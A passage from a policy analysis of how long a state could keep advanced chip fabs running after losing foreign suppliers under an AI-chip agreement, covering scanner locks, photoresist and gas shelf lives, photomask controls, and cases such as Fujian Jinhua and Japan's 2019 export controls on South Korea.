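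Calibration could be a more serious limit. According to the columnist cited by Asia Times, taking a scanner apart can let in particles and erase the reference points its sensors depend on, and fixing this requires the maker's procedures and software keys. Asia Times also repeated a claim that a Chinese company had dismantled a DUV scanner, failed to reassemble it and asked ASML for help. The claim came from a single social media post, and no other source has confirmed it.

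There is better evidence that Chinese engineers can work on these machines. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese fabs had used reverse engineering and unofficial suppliers to upgrade parts of their immersion scanners and improve overlay. Replacing selected parts of a working scanner is easier than rebuilding one, but cannibalising scanners for spare parts would require many of the same skills.

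### Software locks

A machine's maker may be able to disable it without waiting for it to wear out. ASML told Dutch officials that it could shut down EUV scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan, according to people quoted in the Taipei Times. TSMC, which owns more of these scanners than any other company, also has ways to disable them. Mark Liu, then its chairman, hinted at this in 2023 when he warned that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories inoperable.

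Software could also make a scanner less accurate instead of stopping it. Lithos Graphien suggested that ASML could issue an update that worsened the overlay of its restricted immersion scanners in China to 2.5 nanometres, the level that export rules then required. Another update could restore the original accuracy if the rules changed. An agreement could use the same method to keep a declared fab's scanners suitable only for older chips.

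However, a remote command only works if the machine can receive it. A government preparing to leave an agreement would disconnect its scanners first, and its engineers might then find a way to undo earlier restrictions. A more reliable lock would need regular renewal, for example with a code that the supplier's engineers entered every three months. The scanner would stop or become less accurate when the code expired, even if nobody could reach the machine.

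A lock of this kind could shorten a breakout more than any limit on long-lived parts, but it would also let a foreign supplier and its government halt a country's chip industry at any time. TSMC had reasons to want a shut-off in case of an invasion, but China would have no such reason to accept one controlled from the Netherlands. A software fault or a hacked supplier could also stop fabs that had broken no rules.

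### Running machines more slowly

A fab could also make parts last longer by running its machines below capacity. If it fired a laser half as often, the chamber would last about twice as long, but the fab would get roughly the same number of wafers from it. Some parts, such as certain seals and electronics, age even when idle, so the fab would get fewer wafers from each of them than at full capacity.

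Slower production would therefore suit a government that expected domestic parts in a year or two and wanted to keep its fabs working until then. One that wanted as many AI chips as possible before other states could respond would run its best machines at full speed and strip the rest for parts.

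## How soon would photoresist and process gases run out?

After a cut-off, a fab would have only the photoresist and process gases in its stores, and only for as long as they stayed usable. It could take spare parts from idle machines, but it could not recover photoresist from finished wafers. If photoresist spoils within a few months, no government could build up a large reserve of it, even if an agreement allowed it.

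### What photoresist is made of

Photoresist is mostly solvent. One 193-nanometre product from the Japanese company JSR is 80–95% PGMEA, a common industrial solvent, 5–25% polymer, which forms the film on the wafer, and 0.1–3% photoacid generator, a compound that releases acid when light hits it, according to JSR Micro's *Material Safety Data Sheet* (2009). When the fab bakes the exposed wafer, the acid breaks bonds in the polymer so that developer can dissolve it. One acid molecule can break many bonds, so chemists call these photoresists chemically amplified.

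Each wavelength of light needs a different photoresist. KrF photoresist is made for the 248-nanometre light of the krypton fluoride lasers in older DUV scanners. The argon fluoride lasers in immersion scanners emit 193-nanometre light, which the carbon rings in KrF photoresist's polymer absorb, so ArF photoresist uses a more transparent acrylic polymer. It must also not leak its ingredients into the water under an immersion scanner's lens.

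EUV photoresist has to work with far fewer photons than argon fluoride resist, because each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, explains that an EUV photon knocks electrons out of the polymer, and these electrons set off the acid generators. The acid can appear some distance from where the light landed, which blurs the pattern. A newer type of resist contains metal oxides, often of tin, which absorb more of the light. Lam Research has developed a version that is deposited from vapour, which wastes less material than spinning a liquid onto the wafer.

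An advanced fab usually needs all three kinds of photoresist, because it prints its coarser layers with older scanners. It could have plenty of EUV photoresist and still have to stop production because it ran out of ArF photoresist.

### How long it keeps

Photoresist ages even in a sealed, dark bottle. Its light-sensitive compounds slowly break down, and metal ions and particles can enter it from the container, according to *Storage and Handling of Photoresists and Ancillaries*, a guide from the German supplier MicroChemicals. In a chemically amplified resist, a little stray acid can attack the polymer before any light reaches it. Aged resist then produces lines of the wrong width, or particles leave defects in the film.

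High-end photoresists have a shelf life of only three to six months and are nearly impossible to stockpile, according to a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times cited in TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). If that is right, spoilage already limits stockpiles about as tightly as a treaty would.

Suppliers give longer figures, but mostly for older or simpler products. MicroChemicals' *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021) lists a shelf life of 12 months from production for most photoresists in one range, and six or nine months for a few. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* lists nine to 13 months for the products it covers. Makers seldom publish a shelf life for ArF or EUV photoresist, which must meet much tighter tolerances.

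A three-month shelf life seems too short as a general rule for photoresist. Bottles have to travel from the factory, often in Japan, and pass checks before a fab can use them. Chipmakers also keep reserves of key materials that last from several weeks to a few months, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026). They could hardly do this if photoresist expired three months after production. Six to 12 months is more plausible for most advanced photoresist, although some EUV products may expire sooner.

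### Can a fab make it last longer?

Refrigeration extends shelf life. ShinEtsuMicroSi's *CEM Temperature and Shelf life Requirements* (2004) covers coatings that fabs apply on top of photoresist to sharpen the image. Many of these last three to six months at room temperature and six to 12 months at 2–4°C. Makers of advanced photoresist already rely on refrigeration, so a fab can't use it to gain extra time. JSR Micro specifies storage at 0–10°C, and the data sheet for a KrF product, *UV6 Positive DUV Photoresist*, gives −1 to 10°C.

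Freezing is less promising. PGMEA stays liquid far below 0°C, but other ingredients could come out of solution and form particles. A government could test each product for this in advance. Without such tests, it would risk ruining wafers with photoresist stored outside the maker's limits.

Reworking old photoresist doesn't restore it. MicroChemicals warns that the particles in it form from the light-sensitive compound, so filtering them out leaves the liquid with too little of that compound. Thinning the resist with fresh solvent makes it age faster.

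Storing the ingredients separately could work better, because dry polymer and photoacid generator should last longer apart than in solution, and the solvent is easy to buy. The stock would also be compact, since solvent makes up at least four-fifths of the JSR product's weight. But the government would need the recipe and a plant able to blend and filter the ingredients to the original standard. Even experienced makers find it hard to keep the quality of EUV photoresist steady, according to Murashige. A stock ceiling should therefore count the special ingredients as well as finished bottles.

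A fab could also use photoresist after its expiry date. MicroChemicals notes that photoresist ages gradually, so an undemanding process can use some products long after they expire. A demanding process may need a different exposure dose or development time even before the expiry date. Kayaku Advanced Materials can arrange official extensions for some products after a check on the batch. A government that had broken an agreement would probably use expired photoresist on coarse layers first and accept some loss of yield.

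### Would spoilage make a stock ceiling unnecessary?

If each bottle of photoresist arrives one month after it is made and the fab always uses its oldest bottles first, a six-month shelf life limits the fab's usable reserve to five months of full production. A 12-month shelf life limits it to 11 months.

The fab in the earlier example starts 20,000 wafers a month and could get 30% of its photoresist from domestic suppliers. With a five-month reserve, it could start 244,000 wafers in the two years after a cut-off. A three-month ceiling on the reserve would reduce that to 204,000, or 16% fewer. With an 11-month reserve, the fab could start 364,000 wafers, and the same ceiling would reduce that by 44%. The benefit of a ceiling therefore depends heavily on the photoresist's shelf life, which makers of advanced photoresist rarely disclose.

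Spoilage is a weaker limit on a fab that normally runs below capacity. If an agreement held a fab to a fifth of its capacity, enough photoresist for five months at full speed would last 25 months at the permitted rate, and most of it would expire before it was used. But the fab could keep the reserve fresh by replacing all of it every five months, buying five times as much as it used and throwing the rest away. A government might accept that waste to stay ready to leave the agreement. A stock ceiling would forbid such a reserve, and a ration tied to measured use would make it hard to maintain.

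### Gases, acids, slurry and wafers

Most gases keep far longer than photoresist. Neon and helium don't react with anything in their containers, so they never spoil. But liquid helium slowly boils away, so long-term reserves are usually compressed gas. A fab can also recycle both gases, because its machines contaminate or release them without changing them chemically.

Recycling can stretch a small stock a long way. If a fab recovers a share r of the gas it uses, a stock of S months lasts

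S / (1 − r)

months. TSMC recovers 80–90% of its helium, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*. At those rates, enough helium for three months without recycling would last between 15 and 30 months. A South Korean industry official gave a much lower figure, about 20% of total demand, in The Star's *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* (2026). At that rate, the same stock would last less than four months. An agreement would have to define the ceiling by how much new gas a fab needs, and lower it if the fab installed better recycling equipment.

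Many speciality etching gases, such as carbon tetrafluoride, also keep for years in an intact cylinder. Unlike helium, they break apart in the machine, and fabs usually destroy what is left in the exhaust. Corrosive gases are harder to store because they can corrode the cylinder and pick up metal from it. Bromine, which chipmakers need for some etching gases, is so toxic that South Korean stocks typically cover no more than six months, according to The Star.

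Hydrogen fluoride, which cleans wafers and etches glass-like films, doesn't break down in storage. But it can pick up metals and particles from its container, and chipmaking requires extremely pure acid. A chemical plant with the right equipment could purify it again. Japan's 2019 export controls on South Korea covered hydrogen fluoride and two other materials.

Polishing slurry degrades in storage, much like photoresist. Its grains gradually settle or clump, and large clumps scratch wafers. Makers typically give it a shelf life of six months to a year, and freezing can ruin it. Blank wafers keep much longer in sealed boxes, and a fab can clean off most of what gathers on their surface. It can also polish and reuse wafers from machine tests, but not wafers made into chips.

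### The neon and helium shortages

Neon makes up most of the gas in a DUV laser. In early 2022, two companies in Ukraine supplied about half the neon that the world's chipmakers used, and both stopped production after Russia invaded. Prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of neon. Many chipmakers had built up stocks after a price shock in 2014. They also bought more neon from other countries, including China, and adjusted their lasers to use less.

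The helium shortage of 2026 was a longer test. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium. Early that year, Iranian attacks and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off most of its exports. South Korean companies had bought 64.7% of their helium from Qatar in 2025, according to The Star. In a Reuters report carried by the Deccan Herald, a supplier said Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium for four to six months.

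Fabs were still running normally in late June despite the helium supply shock. In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru attribute this to long-term contracts, varied suppliers and helium stored in large underground caverns. The caverns held more than a year's supply for the chip industry, which uses about a quarter of all helium. Chipmakers could also outbid almost every other buyer. Samsung and SK Hynix accepted higher prices in new long-term deals, according to TrendForce.

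Governments began protecting their own helium supplies. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*). By November, a supplier to the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor was restricting deliveries. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), had not heard of any plants shutting down.

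Both episodes show that fabs can survive the loss of a major source for months. But they are poor guides to a deliberate cut-off, because in both cases fabs could still buy from other suppliers. If suppliers refused to sell to one country at any price, its fabs could not outbid other customers or draw on helium stored in foreign caverns. They would have only their own stocks, recycling and any supplier outside the agreement. Russia would matter for helium because it is a leading producer and has one of the world's three large storage caverns.

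Other materials came under more strain in 2026. *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock* (Chen, 2026) reports that suppliers of speciality gases and precursors, the chemicals that form deposited films, had to rebuild depleted inventories after 106 days of war. This is consistent with reserves usually lasting a few months. Shortages of PGMEA also threatened photoresist production. In April, a South China Morning Post report cited by TrendForce estimated that existing stocks and some American substitutes could support chip output for about six months.

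### Why a fab can't just switch suppliers

Before a fab uses a new material in production, it has to qualify the material by proving that it works in that particular process. For photoresist, engineers first check the liquid's purity and coat test wafers. They measure line widths and defects, adjust the exposure and baking, and then run complete wafers through the fab to see whether the finished chips work and last.

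Qualifying a gas can take months. According to TrendForce, Samsung and SK Hynix typically need about a year to qualify a photoresist, even if the usual supplier changes only a raw material, and longer for their most advanced processes. Much of this time is hard to avoid because one full trial and one correction can each take up to six months.

A government in a hurry could skip the reliability tests and start production once the printed lines looked right. This might save many months, but problems in the photoresist don't always show up at that stage.

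In January 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist had damaged wafers at its Fab 14B in Taiwan. According to TSMC (2019), abnormal treatment of one component had created a foreign polymer in the photoresist. Although neither the supplier nor the product was new, TSMC noticed the problem only when yields fell on its 12- and 16-nanometre lines.

TSMC expected the incident to cut its revenue that quarter by about $550 million. It planned to replace the lost wafers in the next quarter, so most of the revenue was delayed rather than lost. TSMC later reported a loss of NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million) from the incident in its annual report.

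Media estimates of the number of wafers damaged in the photoresist incident at TSMC's Fab 14B ranged from 10,000 to 30,000, but TSMC never confirmed them, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*. The true number was probably higher, because even 30,000 wafers would imply revenue of more than $18,000 per wafer, when wafers of that generation sold for only several thousand dollars. TSMC also scrapped more wafers than it had first expected.

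TSMC could recover because it still had good photoresist, blank wafers and time on its machines. After a cut-off, the same mistake would use up supplies that the fab could not replace. If a fab with a three-month reserve ruined one month's wafers, it would lose a third of it. A government could reduce this risk by qualifying substitutes while it was still in the agreement and could compare them with the original material.

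### Which supplies would a ceiling limit most?

The table ranks the main materials by how tightly a three-month stock ceiling would limit a fab that lost its foreign suppliers. It leaves out domestic production, which could change the order. The ranking is a judgement, and the storage times are approximate.

| Rank | Material | How long it keeps | How a fab could stretch its stock |
|---|---|---|---|
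| 1 | EUV and ArF immersion photoresist | Probably 6–12 months in the cold | Use it after expiry on coarse layers |
| 2 | Speciality etching and deposition gases | Often years, less for reactive ones | Adjust the process to use less |
| 3 | Polishing slurry | About 6–12 months | Use less per wafer |
| 4 | Blank wafers | A year or more, with cleaning | Use some test wafers for production |
| 5 | Hydrogen fluoride | A year or more, if it stays pure | Purify it again |
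| 6 | Neon | Indefinitely | Purify and reuse most of it |
| 7 | Helium | Indefinitely as a gas | Recycle up to 80–90% |

Photoresist ranks first because a fab uses it up, can't recycle it and needs about a year to qualify a replacement. Slurry ranks below the speciality gases because a government could store many of those gases for years if no rule prevented it. A fab can't run without blank wafers either, but they are more standardised, so it can change suppliers more easily.

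A ceiling on stockpiles would change a government's options most for long-lasting speciality gases. Without one, a fab could quietly store several years' supply. Photoresist has a shorter shelf life, so a fab could not do the same with it unless it kept replacing the stock or learned to blend its own.

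## How long do photomasks and pellicles last?

A fab needs the right photomasks as well as photoresist and gases. Controls on masks would mainly delay the first forbidden chips, so the value of these controls depends on how quickly a state could make a new set.

### Making a set of masks

A mask starts as a blank. A DUV blank is a plate of very pure quartz, about 15 centimetres square, with a thin film that blocks light. An EUV blank is a mirror made of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, covered by a ruthenium cap and a film that absorbs EUV light.

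Engineers convert the chip design into instructions for a mask-writing machine, adjusting the shapes to allow for how light spreads. This step took more than 21 hours on average for 10- and 7-nanometre masks, according to a 2017 poll of mask makers in Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. The mask shop coats the blank with a resist that reacts to electrons, and the machine draws the pattern with an electron beam. The shop then develops the resist and etches the pattern into the film.

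Older mask-writing machines use one beam, while multi-beam writers use hundreds of thousands at once. Mask makers reported an average of 12.14 hours per mask on multi-beam writers, according to TMCnet (2020). In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Changing Mask Landscape*, an engineer at Micron, an American memory-chip maker, said that some dense EUV masks would take days or weeks on a single-beam machine.

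The shop next inspects the mask, repairs its flaws, cleans it and attaches a pellicle if the fab uses one. Inspection with DUV light can miss flaws buried inside an EUV mask's mirror. Machines that inspect with EUV light can find them but are very expensive. Experts polled for Fujimura and Willis's *12th eBeam initiative survey* (2024) estimated that shops inspected 30% of EUV masks with EUV light in 2023 and would inspect 63% by 2026. Inspection and repair now delay mask shops more than mask writing does, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*.

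The mask makers in the 2020 survey reported that 91% of their EUV masks were good. If failures are independent, a shop that writes 20 EUV masks has about a 15% chance of getting every one right the first time.

In the 2017 poll, mask sets for the 7- to 10-nanometre generations averaged 76 masks. Some sets had more than 100 before EUV arrived, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. EUV has since reduced the number, but the lithography consultant Harry Levinson estimated in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025) that an EUV mask costs around six times as much as a DUV one.

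A 7-nanometre photomask set cost about $10.5 million, according to SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020). SemiAnalysis expected sets to approach $40 million at 3 nanometres. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Levinson gave a range of $10–20 million for a highly complex chip. Even a $40 million set would add only $400 to the cost of each chip if a government made 100,000 AI chips, so the cost would not deter it.

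Making a mask took almost 12 days on average in the 2017 poll and 11 days in a 2019 survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering, but both averages predate most EUV production. By 2025, many customers of the mask maker Photronics cared more about delivery time than cost, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*.

### Haze on DUV masks

Cleaning leaves traces of sulphate on a mask. Under 193-nanometre light, the sulphate can combine with ammonia from the air to form tiny crystals. The pellicle can't keep this haze out because it grows underneath the pellicle. Eventually the haze blocks enough light to spoil the printed pattern.

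The fab can then send the mask for cleaning, which means removing the pellicle and fitting a new one. Removing the old pellicle's glue can leave more sulphate behind and help the haze return, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Haze and sun for mask symposium*. The article reports that 193-nanometre light also damages pellicles, which darkens the image. At the time, this was the main reason fabs returned such masks.

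Haze crystals used to form quickly on masks. Entegris, an American company that sells contamination controls, worked with the Taiwanese memory maker Inotera to get 20,000 wafers from a mask before its first cleaning. A mask can be used again after cleaning. The lithography editor Levenson described a dry cleaning method that removed haze crystals and restored the mask's performance.

DUV masks now last much longer. Glen Scheid of Micron's mask centre said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV* that the company gets hundreds of thousands of wafers from an immersion mask. In a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, a mask good for 300,000 wafers would last 15 months.

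### Particles and cleaning damage on EUV masks

Many EUV masks run without a pellicle, so particles inside the scanner can land directly on the pattern and spoil wafers until the fab notices and cleans the mask. Chen's *Mask Contamination* cites an ASML target of one new particle per 10,000 wafers and a more recent assumption by Micron of one per 20,000.

Each cleaning slightly damages the mask. Micron found changes in the width and shape of the pattern after a single cleaning, and some vulnerable features printed much less reliably after ten. TSMC found that oxygen could pass through the ruthenium cap during cleaning and make the surface peel. Chen assumes one cleaning every 20,000 wafers and a life of ten cleanings, which gives 200,000 wafers per mask, or about 20 million exposures at roughly 100 exposures per wafer.

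This estimate is rough, but experts agree that EUV masks without pellicles wear out sooner than DUV masks. Chen cites a lifetime ratio of one to five. In a 2024 survey, 45% of experts thought that an EUV mask without a pellicle lasted less than 40% as long as a DUV mask with one.

Even so, mask wear would hardly limit a breakout. The fab in the earlier example could start 204,000 wafers in two years under a three-month stock ceiling, and one set of EUV masks would last for nearly all of them. Fabs also keep duplicate masks so that production can continue while they clean or inspect one.

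### Can a fab do without EUV pellicles?

Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, says DUV pellicles last a long time but EUV pellicles may need replacing once a week. TSMC reportedly had to replace its EUV pellicles every three or four days, at more than $10,000 each (Chen 2025, *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles*). Micron's Ezequiel Russell says newer pellicles made of carbon nanotubes last for fewer than 10,000 wafers and shatter inside the scanner when they fail.

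Tests by the Korean maker S&S Tech gave even shorter lifetimes. A metal silicide pellicle broke after five hours under a powerful light source, and a coated nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours in scanner-like conditions. Researchers want more than 315 hours, according to *Transverse Deflection for Extreme Ultraviolet Pellicles*.

If each pellicle lasts 10,000 wafers, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and uses 20 EUV masks would need 40 pellicles a month, so a three-month stock would be 120. But the fab could run without pellicles, as Micron already does, which makes them a less promising item to ration.

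Going without a pellicle is riskier for large AI chips than for memory chips. A scanner can print a patch of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and a large AI chip fills almost all of it. One badly placed particle on the mask can therefore ruin every chip on a wafer. If eight smaller chips share the patch, the same particle ruins only one in eight. Memory chips also have spare circuits that can take over from faulty ones.

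The loss could still be tolerable. Suppose each of 20 EUV masks picks up one particle per 20,000 wafers, every particle ruins the chip, and the fab checks for particles every 100 wafers. Across the 20 masks, a particle would land about once every 1,000 wafers, and the fab would print an average of 50 bad wafers before finding it, so it would lose about 5% of its wafers. At ASML's older target rate, it would lose about 10%.

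Removing the pellicle also lets more light through. EUV light passes through the pellicle twice, so one that transmits 90% per pass lets through only 81% in total. A fab without pellicles could run its scanners faster, which might make up for much of the lost output. Rationing pellicles would therefore do little to slow a breakout.

### Permitting only approved designs

Each mask set serves one design, so an agreement could use masks to single out AI chips. It couldn't do this by rationing photoresist or spare parts. Barnett and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check whether fabs make only authorised designs, and counting masks would be one way to do this.

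Under such a rule, a technical body would approve each advanced design before a mask shop wrote the masks, and the state would register every finished mask. Masks for AI chips would need tighter controls. The agreement could limit the number of copies and require them to be sealed between production runs or kept in a store that opens only with keys from both the fab and the inspectors.

The masks could also help enforce a cap on AI chip production. Every wafer has to pass under every mask in the set, so inspectors would need a reliable count of exposures for only one layer, including those made with duplicate masks. They would also have to allow for test wafers and repeated exposures.

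Deciding which designs to approve would be harder. A graphics chip for games can be very similar to an AI chip, so approval would have to depend on what the chip can do rather than its name. The customer's name isn't reliable either. Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other Chinese companies, according to SemiAnalysis. The technical body would need to see the design, and chip companies would worry about leaks.

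Joint custody would also end if the state expelled the inspectors and broke the seals. To guard against this, the agreement could require a few masks from each AI chip's set to be kept abroad between production runs, because a fab missing even one mask can't finish the chip. But the state could then replace only the missing masks.

### How quickly could a state write new masks?

A government with its own mask shop could keep the design files and write a new set after leaving. At 12.14 hours per mask, one multi-beam writer would take about 38 days to write 76 masks. If the last mask took about 11 more days to finish, the whole set would take seven weeks. Four writers would cut that to about three weeks if inspection and repair kept up.

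The delay could be even shorter, because the fab doesn't need the whole set of masks to start. A wafer can spend months in production, so the shop could write the masks in the order the fab uses them, and the fab could start its first wafers after about 12 days. If production took six months, the fab would need a new mask every two or three days on average, and one mask writer can produce almost two a day. Custody of finished masks might therefore delay a well-prepared state by only two weeks, rather than the three months assumed in the earlier example.

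A state could avoid even that delay by making a secret set in advance. A standard quartz plate weighs about a third of a kilogram, so 76 of them weigh about 25 kilograms. Unlike photoresist, a carefully stored mask does not expire quickly.

The rule would work better against a state that has no suitable AI chip design. Designing a complex chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and engineers have to adapt each design to a particular manufacturing process. But China already has designs for its own fabs. SMIC has made tens of thousands of wafers of the main part of Huawei's AI chip without EUV, according to SemiAnalysis.

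### Which items are worth controlling?

The most useful place to monitor masks is at the machines that write them, because every new mask has to pass through one and there are far fewer machines than masks. Inspectors at declared mask shops could compare each job with the list of approved designs and look for extra copies. Inspections would have to cover independent mask makers as well as chipmakers' own shops, because chipmakers are outsourcing more conventional masks while keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house, according to Wang (2026), *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*. China's independent makers include New Ray Mask, which was preparing to list on the stock market, according to DIGITIMES (2026), *Former SMIC CEO targets China photomask IPO after 12-inch wafer bet*.

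Monitoring mask writers would make it harder to prepare a secret set of photomasks, but the writers would still be in the country after the inspectors left. Supplier states could then cut off spare parts and servicing, although a writer would need to run for only a few weeks to make one set.

Denying a state multi-beam writers in the first place would have a larger effect on EUV masks. In the survey by Fujimura and Willis, 95% of experts agreed that these masks need multi-beam writers. If each EUV mask took a week on a single-beam machine, 20 masks would take one machine 20 weeks. Four machines could write them in five weeks, though, and a government could accept slower work than a commercial shop could. Denial would do less to stop a state from making DUV immersion masks, which it could write on older machines.

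Inspection machines are a weaker control point. A shop without EUV-light inspection could print test wafers and look for repeated defects. This would use scanner time and photoresist, but it would let the shop find and repair the worst flaws.

Blanks are easier to ration because each new mask uses one up. The 2019 survey counted 599,536 masks from 11 companies over a year, and only 2,789 were EUV. The EUV number has grown since, but tracking each EUV blank still looks practical. DUV blanks are much harder to track. The average company in the survey made about 4,500 masks a month, so 80 missing blanks would be less than 2% of its monthly use.

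Limiting stock to a set number of months' supply would not work well even for EUV blanks. A fab that introduces ten designs a year, each with 20 EUV masks, and needs two copies of each mask would use about 440 blanks a year, allowing for failures. A three-month stock would be 110 blanks, enough to make one set of EUV masks for each of five new designs. Suppliers should therefore ship EUV blanks only for specific approved masks and replace a failed blank only when the mask shop returns it. The shop would need a few spares to avoid delays, but the country's total would have to stay below about 20 so that it could not write a full EUV set from them.

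A stricter agreement could require declared fabs to buy all their advanced masks from shops in other countries. A state that left the agreement would then need to build its own mask shop before it could make new masks. But the foreign shop would see every detail of the chips, and Wang reports that memory makers have long resisted outsourcing for fear of losing their intellectual property. China and the United States would be even less likely to give their designs to a rival's mask shop.

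The best combination is probably to monitor all advanced mask writers, ration EUV blanks mask by mask, and count AI chip masks to help enforce production caps. For a state that relies on DUV immersion and has its own mask shops, these controls would mostly help detect preparations for a breakout and would delay production by only a few weeks.

A planned change in mask size could strengthen controls on EUV masks. TSMC aims to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and to be ready to use them in production by 2033, according to *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers* (Huang, 2026). Mask shops would have to redesign or replace nearly all their machines, so an agreement already in force could register each new mask writer and blank from its first delivery. However, existing EUV scanners would still accept 6-inch masks, and a state could keep its old writers to make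 them.

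## What happened to chipmakers that lost their suppliers?

Most figures for how long parts, photoresist and masks last come from fabs that could still buy more. There is less evidence from fabs that could not, but five cases since 2018 provide some. A new Chinese memory fab stopped production within months of an American ban. South Korea's chipmakers and two of China's largest kept running despite restrictions, and Russia's old fabs got parts through traders.

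### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua spent $6 billion on a fab in south-eastern China to make DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. It was developing the manufacturing process with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. By October 2018 a pilot line was making 5,000 usable wafers a month. Full production of about 60,000 was months away, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018).

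At the end of that month, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Days later, the Justice Department charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from Micron.

A ban by one government removed nearly all of Jinhua's outside help. Applied Materials' engineers left on the day of the ban, and Lam and KLA recalled theirs. ASML is a Dutch company, but its engineers also left within days and abandoned their work on a second production line. UMC suspended its development work too.

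Reports differ on when production stopped. SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018) relayed media reports in late November that Jinhua's production line had shut down completely. But Bloomberg reported that month that Jinhua meant to keep producing. Trucks were still bringing chemicals such as ammonia, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura was still shipping machines. In early 2019, a Financial Times report republished by BusinessDay cited two people close to Jinhua and UMC who expected production to end by March, about five months after the ban, because imported materials were running out.

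Jinhua's stocks of materials are not public, but they must have been small. A two-week supply for the planned full production would have lasted six months at 5,000 wafers a month, and Jinhua apparently had less than that of at least one imported material.

More materials might not have saved Jinhua's fab, because it was also losing the engineers who knew how to run it. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan by early 2019. Some left as soon as the Justice Department filed charges, and an American official thought others feared the legal risk of staying. Cutting off supplies under an agreement would not normally threaten engineers with prosecution, so it would probably do less damage than Jinhua suffered.

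The collapse may not have been permanent either, though the evidence of a recovery is weak. According to an anonymous post in tphuang and PopularScience's *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a defence forum, Jinhua is mass-producing DRAM again and plans to expand in 2026.

### South Korea

In July 2019, Japan stopped letting its companies use bulk licences to ship three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic for flexible screens. Each contract now needed its own licence, with details of the product and its user (Makioka and Zhang, 2023, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*). Japan said South Korea's controls on reselling sensitive goods were too weak, but the two governments were also arguing about compensation for wartime forced labour.

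South Korea looked very exposed. In the first five months of 2019, it bought 92% of its imported photoresist, 94% of its fluorinated polyimide and 44% of its etching gas from Japan, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). Customs data for 2018 show lower shares of 88% for photoresist, 21% for polyimide and 32% for hydrogen fluoride, probably because they cover broader product categories.

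Press reports at the time put Korean chipmakers' inventories at no more than about three months. Japan approved the first shipment of hydrogen fluoride only in late August, about eight weeks after the controls began (Kim 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*). By then it had approved two shipments of photoresist.

Makioka and Zhang estimated the effect by comparing Japan's exports of these materials to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries. Exports of hydrogen fluoride fell by 97.5% in quantity and 87.9% in value. The remaining exports were therefore nearly five times as expensive per kilogram, perhaps because Korean companies kept buying only the purest grades from Japan.

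Other suppliers filled much of the gap. Japan's share of Korean hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 42% to 4%, and Chinese companies benefited, according to ETNews, a Korean trade newspaper. Korean companies also expanded. ETNews later reported that Soulbrain had doubled its planned output of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and that SK Materials had learned to make the high-purity gas.

Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by about 95%, and Makioka and Zhang raise the possibility that part of this went on to South Korea.

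By contrast, Korean imports of Japanese photoresist jumped in July 2019, probably because buyers were stocking up, then dipped for a few months and recovered. The photoresist controls covered only the EUV type, a small part of the market. In December, Japan began allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales but kept its restrictions on the other two materials, according to *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019).

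South Korea also bought more photoresist from Belgium, probably from a plant majority-owned by the Japanese company JSR. It did not replace Japanese photoresist or polyimide with domestic products. ETNews found that South Korea imported more of both from Japan in 2020 than in 2019.

No large Korean chipmaker is known to have stopped a production line because of Japan's 2019 export controls. Makioka and Zhang found that production by Korean firms, and by Japanese companies' subsidiaries in South Korea, increased afterwards. Weak demand for memory chips in 2019 gave fabs more time to test substitutes. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

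The other suppliers were especially important. Suppose a fab had three months' stock of hydrogen fluoride and lost the 44% of its supply that came from Japan. If its other suppliers kept delivering and their acid was good enough, the stock would last

3 / 0.44 ≈ 6.8 months

After a 92% loss of photoresist supply, a three-month stock would last only 3.3 months. Japan's controls had the largest effect on trade in the material that South Korea could most easily buy elsewhere. A full ban on photoresist would have been a much harder test, but Japan never imposed one.

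### YMTC

YMTC, a Chinese company based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. It lost its American engineers under the October 2022 rules, and the United States added it to the trade blacklist that December.

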